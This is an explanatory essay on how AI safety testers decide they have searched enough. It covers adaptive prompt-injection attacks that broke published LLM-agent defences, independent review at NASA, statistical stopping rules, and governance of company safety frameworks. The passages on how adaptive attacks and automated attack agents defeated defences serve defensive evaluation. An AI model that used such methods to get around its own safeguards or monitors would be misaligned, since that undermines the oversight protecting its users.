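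Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which uses fixed rules to decide which actions an agent may take, whatever the agent has read. Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test was small, with one weak model and one type of attack, and the researchers don't claim it settles the matter. Such rules may still be harder to beat, because an attacker who fools the model must also find a harmful action that the rules allow.

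### When does a break show that the author stopped too early?

A flaw often looks obvious once someone has pointed it out, which makes it easy to blame the author unfairly. Suppose 100 authors each rightly stop testing when there is a 9% chance that a flaw remains. About nine of the defences will still have flaws. Someone who hears only about those nine will think their authors were careless, although they stopped at the same level of risk as the other 91.

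A complete list of defences helps to correct for this, and the 2018 study came close to having one. Seven of its nine defences failed, and all seven had the same weakness. If the failures had been independent and each author had knowingly accepted a 30% risk, seven or more would have failed only about 0.4% of the time, making bad luck a poor explanation. Because the failures were not independent, the result could reflect one shared blind spot more than seven separate decisions to stop early.

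The later studies can't give a failure rate, because the attackers chose which defences to test. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences to illustrate different ideas, though they reported on every one they picked. Nasr and colleagues also wanted variety, but they left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks were bound to fail against such defences in most of the test tasks. These defences suit only some kinds of work, but if Nasr and colleagues had included them, they would not have broken every defence they tested, as they did with the twelve they chose.

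Publishing habits distort the record further. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics rarely count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attackers tend to publish when they can break eight or ten at once. An attacker who tries and fails presumably has even less to publish. On the other hand, most defences never face a serious outside test. More than thirty published defences against adversarial examples have failed under later analysis, but the same researchers found 1,652 papers that might describe such defences. They could run the code from only 46, often because the software was out of date. Nobody knows how many of the untested defences would survive.

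Outsiders may also have far more resources. Nasr and colleagues used a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. A typical academic team could not have hired 500 attackers. Skill also matters. Nicholas Carlini took part in the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, and an attack that seems simple to him may not occur to someone who has never broken a defence.

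It is fairer to judge authors by whether a search within their resources, using methods known at the time, would probably have found the flaw. Authors have one advantage over outside testers, since they already have a working copy of their defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) mention in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. The same attack would therefore have taken authors about a sixth of the time.

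By this test, the 2020 study gives the clearest evidence of early stopping. The tools were well known, the successful attacks were simple, and in several cases the designers' own results showed signs of a problem. The 2018 cases are mixed. Some of the successful attacks needed a technique that Athalye and colleagues had only just developed, but the team with the 80% and 67% results could have seen from its own figures that it had more work to do.

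The 2025 study is also mixed evidence that designers stopped testing too early. The typical successful attack needed only 13 to 110 queries to the model, depending on the combination of model and defence, and Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini model at under $10. But the attack program used software and a language model from 2025, and some of the defences dated from 2024. The designers of those defences couldn't have run the same search, although they could have tried weaker programs or attacked their defences by hand. The contest is no evidence against the designers, because they didn't have the resources to run one.

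According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler broke both released Circuit Breakers models every time after making only three changes to an attack that the defence's designers had used themselves. The designers had chosen the right attack but stopped testing before they had adjusted it properly.

An author can pass this test even if the search ended too early for everyone else. If a company plans to protect millions of users with a defence, a $20,000 contest may be well worth its cost, even though the academics who invented the defence can't pay for it. In that case, the fault lies with whoever relies on the defence without paying for more testing.

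The test also doesn't show why an author stopped. Someone who misread a failed attack may have overestimated how thorough the search was, or may have been relieved that the attack failed and looked no further. Authors risked little by stopping early, because a near-zero attack success rate makes a defence look impressive, and in 2019 only about one paper re-examined old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

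### The advice to authors, and whether they follow it

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues tells authors to "completely switch their frame of mind" once they have built a defence, and try as hard as possible to show that it doesn't work. Trying hard may not be enough, so the guide also lists checks that can expose a weak attack. An attack should always succeed if the attacker can change an image without limit. An attacker with more information should do better than one with less. A new attack should also work on a defence already known to be broken. Authors should also release their code so that others can attack the defence more easily.

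Testers can also check whether a search ended too soon by doubling the length of the attack and seeing whether it succeeds more often. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in its tests, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but 66% at the largest budget.

Doubling the length of an attack doesn't help when the attack is looking in the wrong places. The main program that Nasr and colleagues used could make 800 queries but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. An author who doubled its run from 200 queries to 400 would probably have seen little change and felt safe. Yet human contestants beat every task on which the program failed. The guide warns that a useless defence could pass all its checks and asks readers not to follow the list blindly.

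By 2020, nearly all researchers who worked on images were following the main recommendation and running adaptive tests. The practice became less common when attention moved to language models. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing of language model defences worse than image researchers' testing was a decade earlier.

Testing practice in 2026 is uneven. Narisetty and colleagues found that the main results for defences like Progent still come mostly from static tests, although Progent's designers had tried some adaptive attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reviews three recent defences for agents that browse the web. One team had hardened its defence against adaptive text attacks, another had tested its filter against a single fixed attack, and the third had not considered attacks tailored to its defence.

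Researchers who run adaptive tests must still decide which failed attacks to take seriously. *APEX* (2026) presents a defence for AI agents and reports that no adaptive attack succeeded on two benchmarks. On another benchmark, the researchers tried an attack program that did little better than ordinary attacks. They left it out of their adaptive results because it put so little pressure on the defence. The paper discloses this and acknowledges that a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks. By the standards of the 2019 guide, such a result would be a reason to improve the attack before trusting the defence.

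*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that develop new attacks automatically, and proposes that any new defence should at least survive them. With such agents available, authors may soon find it harder to say that they lacked the resources for a better search for attacks.

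## Does independent review find more?

The researchers who broke other people's AI defences knew different attacks than the designers did, had no stake in the defence, and didn't answer to anyone on the team that built it. A company that hires a reviewer may get only one of these advantages.

*Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) describes three kinds of independence set out in a standard from the engineering body IEEE. Reviewers have technical independence if they did not build the system and form their own understanding of the problem. They have managerial independence if they choose what to examine and can report their findings without pressure from the developers. They have financial independence if the developers don't control their budget, and so can't cut it when a deadline approaches.

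A reviewer can be independent of the designer in knowledge, reporting line or money. A colleague from another department may think differently from the designer but have the same boss. An outside firm doesn't report to the designer's boss, but may depend on the designer for its next contract.

### What a second searcher adds

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out how much a second search is worth. Suppose A and B search separately. For any one flaw, the chance that both miss it is A's chance of missing it multiplied by B's. Averaging over all the flaws gives:

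share of flaws both miss = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if B tends to miss the flaws that A misses, negative if B tends to catch them, and zero if their misses are unrelated. If each misses half the flaws, the pair misses 25% when their misses are unrelated, 50% when they miss exactly the same flaws and B adds nothing, and none when B catches everything A misses.

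Most pairs fall in between. Suppose half of a scheme's flaws are slips and half are misunderstandings, and the designer misses 10% of the slips and 90% of the misunderstandings. A colleague with the same strengths and weaknesses would leave the pair missing 41% of all flaws. A stranger with the opposite pattern would bring that down to 9%, even though all three people miss half the flaws alone. Even a much weaker stranger, who misses 95% of the slips and 45% of the misunderstandings, would bring it down to 25%. So the reviewer who finds the most flaws alone is not always the best second reviewer.

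When the same method is used twice, the covariance can't be negative, because flaws that are hard to find the first time are usually hard to find the second time too. Littlewood and colleagues adapted this result from research on software diversity, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that they won't all make the same mistakes. In experiments, the programs tended to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for every team. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that several versions are clearly more reliable than one, but that researchers disagree about how much.

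Littlewood and colleagues applied the formula to an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers trained some students to check code by reading it and others to test it by running it. The 27 checkers and 36 testers in the analysis searched two programs, each with eight planted faults based on real ones. In one case 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the checkers missed. The table gives the share of faults that different pairs would be expected to miss.

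| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One checker and one tester, if their misses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A mixed pair did best on both programs, even though the covariance for Program 1 was slightly positive. These figures were calculated from individual miss rates rather than measured in real pairs, and eight faults per program is a small sample. None of the students had written the programs, so the figures don't cover designers testing their own work. The gain came from using a different method, so a designer may be able to get some of it alone by using a second method.

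The formula counts every flaw equally, but Littlewood and colleagues show that it also works if each flaw is weighted by how often it makes the program fail. The weighting matters because a reviewer can find many flaws without making a system much safer.

### Reviewers on NASA's software

In independent verification and validation, a separate team checks a software project at each stage, from the written requirements to the finished program. Two studies connected with NASA directly tested whether this finds more problems and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

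In a Virginia Tech study for NASA's Langley Research Center, two groups built software from the same requirements, but only one had independent reviewers. According to *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), that group found its errors earlier, removed them faster and produced a substantially more robust system. Arthur and Nance report that it found errors a full phase earlier and removed them with half the effort. They add that both groups had people checking the work, so the study compared independent checking with ordinary checking.

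The weakness is that there were only two groups. If the group with independent reviewers also had better programmers, data on hundreds of errors could not separate the two effects. An earlier report, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), has the same set-up and similar findings, but it probably describes the same experiment rather than a replication.

The less favourable result came from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory in 1981. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compared two satellite projects that had independent reviewers with two earlier ones that did not. The reviewers checked the requirements and the design, ran their own tests, and reported every problem without fixing any.

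They seem to have been very good at catching requirements errors, meaning mistakes or ambiguities in what the program was supposed to do. The share of requirements errors among all errors reported after coding began was 84 to 90% smaller than in the earlier projects. But complex design errors, which involve several parts of a program, were no less common. The finished programs had more errors in use than average for such software, and the two projects cost about 85% more than the earlier pair.

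The 85% figure is probably too high an estimate of the cost of review, because the two earlier projects were unusually cheap. Development cost about 30% more than average for this kind of work, and the reviewers' effort added 16 to 18% of the development cost. Together these put the total at about 50% above average, which is still a large increase for a product that was no better.

Page remarks that people make many mistakes when they first use a method, overcorrect the second time, and get it right for their own circumstances only on the third. That may be true, but the same could be said of any method that has just failed. The study is also a poor test of independence because the reviewers worked for the same contractor as the developers, though in a different area, and had similar experience, so they may have had the same blind spots about design. With only two projects on each side, the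 result could also be due to chance. The laboratory's later paper on these projects, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, reached the same negative conclusion.

Both studies found that independent reviewers can catch some errors earlier. The 1981 study suggests that they help most with vague or misread requirements, as Myers would have expected. Neither study is large enough to settle whether independent review makes the finished product safer.

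Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, studied the flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle before and after independent review began in 1988. Software from before that date flew with nine errors of the most serious kind, which could cause an explosion or loss of control. Later software flew with only one, in code that never ran. In the last few years of the study, the review took about 3% of the software budget.

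Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway. Each new release changed only about a tenth of the code, so the rest had already been tested and used for years. There had also been more time to find errors in older software. Zelkowitz and Rus accept that other improvements in development may have helped.

The reviewers' findings are more direct evidence that the developers had stopped too early. The reviewers found five errors of the most serious kind after the developers had released versions of the software to NASA. Each version still had about a year of further checks before it flew, so somebody else might have caught the errors, but the developers had finished their own main round of testing without finding them.

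The Shuttle reviewers worked for a separate company, had their own budget, and reported separately to NASA's managers. But their offices were alongside the developers', they talked to the developers informally, and they spent more time examining the developers' tests than running their own. This suggests that reviewers can stay close enough to understand a system without giving up control of what they examine or report. They also raised many false alarms. Of 164 issues they rated as serious, 84 led to no change in the software, though some of these prompted clearer documents or further tests.

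Reviewers also need access to early documents. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined 695 errors that independent reviewers found in the Shuttle's launch-day software. The reviewers found 88% of the errors before coding began where they had a full set of early documents, but only 25% where they did not. The study had no comparison group and no data on how serious the errors were, and one of its authors worked for the company that had done the reviewing.

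### Who chooses and pays the reviewer?

Heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which they normally choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effects of changing that arrangement.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in their smoke. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below the usual cost of a proper one, so some auditors probably never took the measurements. The rules already barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years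 in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which moved to a new system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned more.

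False reports that a factory was within the limits fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more skilled or more honest auditors.

It is less clear which part of the new system mattered most, because the factories got all of it together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. A fixed fee alone, for example, would not stop a factory from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers introduced it for all the reassigned factories at once, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

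These auditors had an easier job than someone looking for an unknown flaw in a safety scheme. They knew what to measure and how, and mainly needed a reason to do it honestly. A reviewer with better incentives can search harder for an unknown flaw and still miss it because they don't think of the right idea.

A safety scheme is also harder to recheck, because nobody has the right answer to compare with the reviewer's. A client could plant a few known flaws, or pay another team to search part of the same system. Comparing the two teams' findings can also help estimate how many flaws both missed.

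### Can you ask someone to disagree?

An organisation that can't bring in an outsider may ask one of its own people to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant favoured a low award and saw that two others agreed. In some groups, another member argued for a high award. Participants believed either that this person was sincere or that the experimenter had assigned the role of devil's advocate. The researchers had written the arguments in advance, so they were the same in both cases.

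Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Sincere dissent led them to think more widely, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth's follow-up experiment measured the number and quality of people's solutions to a problem. People who heard a sincere dissenter did better than those who heard any version of the devil's advocate, including one whom the group knew to agree with the position they were assigned to argue.

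In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. She adds that one person who challenges a unanimous majority can free others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong.

These experiments measured how people responded to an argument, not how many flaws anyone found. An attack that gets past an AI filter works whether or not the tester sincerely dislikes the filter. Sincerity probably matters more when nobody can run a test, as with a story about how a future AI might deceive its developers. A team can easily dismiss such a story if it knows the speaker is playing a part.

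Sincerity may also affect how long someone searches. A devil's advocate can stop after making a respectable case, but someone who really doubts a scheme has a reason to continue until the doubt is resolved. Nemeth's experiments did not test this. A committed critic may also accept weak objections, so it would be better to invite them to search for flaws than to let them decide alone which objections are valid.

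### Matching the reviewer to the problem

If designers overrate their own search, they need a reviewer with different knowledge. A separate budget and manager won't help much if the reviewer learned the same methods from the same people. A company could test for different knowledge by giving several candidates a system with known flaws. It should look for someone who catches the flaws its own staff miss, even if that person finds fewer in total. The reviewer still has to understand the system, and the Shuttle reviewers' close contact with the developers probably helped with that.

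If designers want a particular answer, the reporting line matters more than the reviewer's knowledge. Designers should not be able to end the review, choose which findings reach senior managers, or decide alone what counts as a flaw. If they can do any of these, even an expert with different knowledge offers little protection. A reviewer who hopes for another contract also has a reason to want the same answer as the client.

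The hardest case is a designer who wouldn't bear all the harm from a missed flaw. Paying reviewers from a separate fund gives them one less reason to please the designer, but doesn't ensure that anyone will pay for enough review. Even NASA, which had strong reasons to avoid a disaster, limited the Shuttle review because of its cost. In 1992 it cut the number of software functions under review from 15 to six. The budget needs to come from someone who is accountable for the harm, such as a regulator or an insurer.

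The findings also need to have consequences. In Gujarat, factories under the new system reduced their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties. An AI company that chooses and pays its own reviewer and can ignore the report may still learn about flaws it would have missed, but it can also stop testing whenever that suits it.

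## Can a rule fixed in advance decide when to stop?

A company could give up the freedom to end its own testing whenever it likes by writing down a stopping rule before the first test. Statisticians have several ways to use a team's results to estimate what it has missed, so the team can commit to testing until that estimate is low enough.

### Counting clean tests

Suppose a team runs n tests and none of them fails. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication:

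95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 / n

After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. If each test had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a higher failure rate, 300 passes would be even less likely. The formula works for more than about 30 tests.

The tests must be independent and come from the same mix of situations that the scheme will face in use. Three hundred small variations on one prompt are closer to one test than to 300. Each test must also reveal a failure when one happens.

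If a team repairs its scheme after each failure and waits for 300 clean tests in a row, it will eventually get them even if the repairs do nothing. With a true failure rate of 1%, this takes about 1,900 tests on average. A written rule should therefore limit how many times the count can restart, or require a longer clean run after each restart.

An upper bound can also mislead a team that uses it in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. If a team runs 300 clean tests for each of ten kinds of failure, the bounds add up to 10%, although all ten rates are very unlikely to be at their limits. To decide whether another hour of testing is worthwhile, the team needs a best estimate. If it initially thought every failure rate equally likely, it would expect a rate of about 0.3% after 300 clean tests.

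### Counting what turned up only once

A different rule is useful when tests keep turning up new things. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953 as a way to estimate the chance that the next specimen in a survey would belong to a new species. For failures, the Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / n

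If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 1.2%. This is because, if the tests were shuffled, the last one would show a new kind only if it were one of the 12 tests whose kind of failure appeared in no other test. Like the 3/n bound, this estimate assumes that every test comes from the same unchanging source.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs. He counted the different paths the inputs took through the program. A new kind of crash would count as a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new kind of crash.

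One of his examples is a widely used program for reading JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which made the chance of a new path about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared once, and the chance was below 1 in a million.

The time since the last discovery made the search look closer to finished at 12 hours than at 24. At 12 hours, the tool had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, compared with only 31 seconds at 24 hours. A team that stopped after 15 minutes without a discovery would have stopped by the 12-hour mark, when Böhme estimated that the tool had found 78% of the paths it could reach. By 24 hours it had found about 98%. A long gap between discoveries can easily occur by chance, so this natural stopping rule can end testing too early.

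The Good-Turing estimate can also be badly wrong, sometimes because it is too cautious. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that one test input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once. In their illustration, a single test pushes the estimated probability of a discovery above 10, although no probability can exceed 1. They solve this by counting the tests that reached something unique, so a test with 1,000 unique discoveries counts once.

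They compared the two methods on eight programs, using a fuzzer that didn't learn from its results. The table gives some of the average times at which a team following each method would have stopped.

| Program | Acceptable chance that the next input reaches new code | Correct time to stop | Good-Turing | Lee and Böhme's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 1 in 1,000 | 6 min | 356 min | 7 min |
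| FreeType | 1 in 10,000 | 93 min | 355 min | 92 min |
| libpng | 1 in 10 million | 292 min | 565 min | 539 min |
| libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 2 min | 781 min | 567 min |

Excluding libpcap, on which both methods failed, Good-Turing typically stopped 127% later than necessary and the new method 17% later. Stopping late wastes computing time but doesn't give users a false sense of safety.

The more dangerous error happens with fuzzers that learn, as most popular ones do. They keep the inputs that reached new code and try variations on them, so their chance of finding a given bug rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that the standard estimates of remaining risk are then far too low. An engineer who relied on them might stop a search that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. Human testers also learn as they work, so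 a team that attacks an AI model by hand may have the same problem.

It is also hard to tell when a search has found everything it can. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long searches of 32 programs and could identify a final plateau for only one. Most of the curves were still climbing steadily when plotted with time on a logarithmic scale, though they seemed to level off on an ordinary graph. The researchers also tried seven statistical estimates of the maximum, and all seven predicted maximums that the search later exceeded.

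One proposed remedy is to ignore these estimates until the number of things seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. In theory, learning no longer gives the fuzzer much advantage by then. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, set out a plan to test this idea, partly on artificial programs whose true maximum is known. They published the plan before they had results, so it doesn't show whether the rule works.

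### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Capture-recapture comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) lists the version for software reviewers among the most common measures of an inspection:

estimated total = (flaws A found × flaws B found) / flaws both found

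Suppose reviewer A finds 20 flaws, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B caught half of the flaws that A found. If B also caught half of all the flaws, there are 30 in total. Together they found 25, so an estimated five remain.

Now suppose there are 60 flaws, and neither reviewer can see 30 of them. The two lists could be exactly the same as in the first case, so the estimate would still be that five flaws remain, when the true number is 35.

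The estimate can also fail when each reviewer has at least a small chance of seeing any given flaw. If both reviewers are good at the same things, their lists overlap more, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a scheme has 30 slips and 30 misunderstandings, and each reviewer catches 90% of the slips and 10% of the misunderstandings. On average they would find about 35 flaws between them. Capture-recapture would suggest that one or two remain, when about 25 do.

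If instead one reviewer were good at slips and the other at misunderstandings, they would together find about 55 of the 60 flaws. But their lists would overlap so little that the formula would give an estimate of more than 100 remaining, so a manager who relied on it would prefer the worse pair.

More reviewers and better models help somewhat. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that software inspections need at least four reviewers to give a suitable estimate, and that capture-recapture has been more accurate than fitting a curve to the number of defects found. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of capture-recapture that account for some flaws being harder to find than others, or some testers being more skilled.

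No version can count flaws that every reviewer was bound to miss. As Liyanage and colleagues explain, the statistician Anne Chao argued in 1984 that any number of species could remain undiscovered if each was rare enough, so she proposed estimating a lower bound on the total. A safety team needs an upper bound, which the reviewers' lists alone can't provide.

### Why the last flaws cost the most

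Testing tends to find the common flaws first, so each later one takes longer to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this with nearly 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines let them find the same flaws in half the time, but finding one more flaw in the same time might require doubling the machines again. If each new flaw requires twice as many machines as the last, the tenth requires 512 times as many as the first.

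This gives defenders some protection. In one of Böhme and Falk's examples, a company increases its machines from 25,000 to 2.5 million and finds five more critical bugs in a month. Once it has fixed those, an attacker running the same tool on 100 times as many machines as the company would find at most about five others in a month.

It also makes testing a very slow way to improve a system that is already good. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years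 of running.

Littlewood and Strigini use a simple calculation to argue that testing alone can't establish extremely low failure rates. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier reason to expect it to be reliable or unreliable. Then:

chance that it runs for another t hours without failing = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again. Critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to see the system run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more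 than a century.

Other evidence can help, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it can close such a large gap. If a company's last ten projects all met their safety target, and nothing else is known about its methods, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. A mathematical proof covers a description of the system, which may differ from the system in use.

Some complex software is very reliable. Telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. But it is hard to know that a system is this reliable before it has been in use for years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

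AI developers can run tests much faster than aircraft engineers can, but people also use their products far more. Three million tests without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate at one in a million. A model that answered a billion queries a day could fail 1,000 times a day without exceeding that bound.

### An attacker chooses the inputs

All these calculations depend on the tests resembling real use. That can be roughly true of aircraft software or ordinary chatbot users, but an attacker looks for the inputs that the tests left out.

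Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a filter. A team that tries 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly see no failures, and the 3/n formula will give an upper bound of 0.03%. That bound is sound for random prompts, but an attacker who finds one prompt that works can reuse it or post it online, and may succeed nearly every time. This is one reason adaptive attacks succeed so much more often than static ones.

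In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme says that the residual risk estimate applies only to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a tool that is no more efficient. The same limit applies when defenders are reassured by the growing effort needed to find each new flaw, because an attacker with a different method may easily find flaws that the company's tool would take years to reach.

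A team could count attackers instead of prompts. None of the 183 outside testers in Anthropic's first test of its prototype filter found a universal jailbreak, so the 3/n upper bound on the success rate is 1.6%, or about 16 in every 1,000 similar people working for a similar time. This is more informative than counting failed prompts, but only if real attackers resemble the testers. Testers who share ideas or all try the same well-known tricks also provide fewer independent trials than there are testers.

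### Forecasting rare failures of AI models

An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once may mean little. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer will pass a single test 99.9% of the time. If people send it 1,000 times, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures before any occur. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then look at the ten riskiest prompts. On a suitable scale, the highest risk rises in roughly a straight line as the number of prompts grows. They extend this line to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in a much larger set.

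The researchers tried this on four Anthropic models with prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which used the whole sample instead of only the riskiest prompts, was too low 72% of the time. Some errors were very large, and a forecast based on ten prompts depends heavily on which ten are in the sample.

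In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt. They alter the model's internal workings to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would probably have contained no failures, and the 3/n bound would have been 0.6%, about 60 times the actual probability.

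This kind of measurement estimates how often a model fails, while red teaming looks for prompts that make it fail. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding such a prompt doesn't establish the failure rate. A team deciding when to stop needs both results, because a failure that happens once in a billion attempts may matter less than one that happens once in a hundred.

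The new methods get much more information from each prompt, but somebody still has to choose the prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in testing and in use come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. Angell and colleagues' method can measure the risk of any prompt a team gives it, but it can't predict which prompt an attacker will think of.

### What a fixed rule can do

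A fixed rule is most useful against motivated stopping. It can apply the same standard to good and bad results, and it prevents a team from responding to a bad result by asking for more tests.

To work, the rule must cover how failures are classified as well as how many tests are run. In the Good-Turing example, 12 kinds of failure had each appeared once in 1,000 tests. If the team decides that all 12 are the same kind, nothing has appeared only once and the estimate drops from 1.2% to zero. Someone without a stake in the result should therefore decide in advance how to classify failures, or classify them without knowing how the choice affects the estimate.

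A stopping rule fixed in advance doesn't make a developer care about harm to other people. A company that would bear little of that harm can choose a lenient threshold and then follow it perfectly. Someone who answers to the public should therefore set the threshold.

A rule also doesn't correct a poor choice of tests. It may make the problem worse, because stopping when a rule is met sounds more scientific than stopping for lack of ideas. A team can reduce this danger by treating the rule as a minimum. Nobody can declare the testing finished until the rule is met, and anyone with a new kind of attack should still be able to reopen the search afterwards.

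## How do AI companies decide that they have tested enough?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Each framework assigns someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, but none includes a rule for when to stop looking for flaws.

### Who decides, and who can object

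Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts write a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releasing models. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors.

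The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, stronger protection or more testing. The company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board can reverse that decision under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework.

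Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. A review of the new version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google DeepMind (2025) describes explicitly deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But the 2025 version of its framework set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models, because its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory.

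At all three companies, the people who make the final judgement normally also have a stake in the release. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, is responsible both for the company's commercial success and for deciding whether its risk assessment is good enough.

Anthropic gives its staff several ways to object. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. The company promises not to retaliate against anyone who does.

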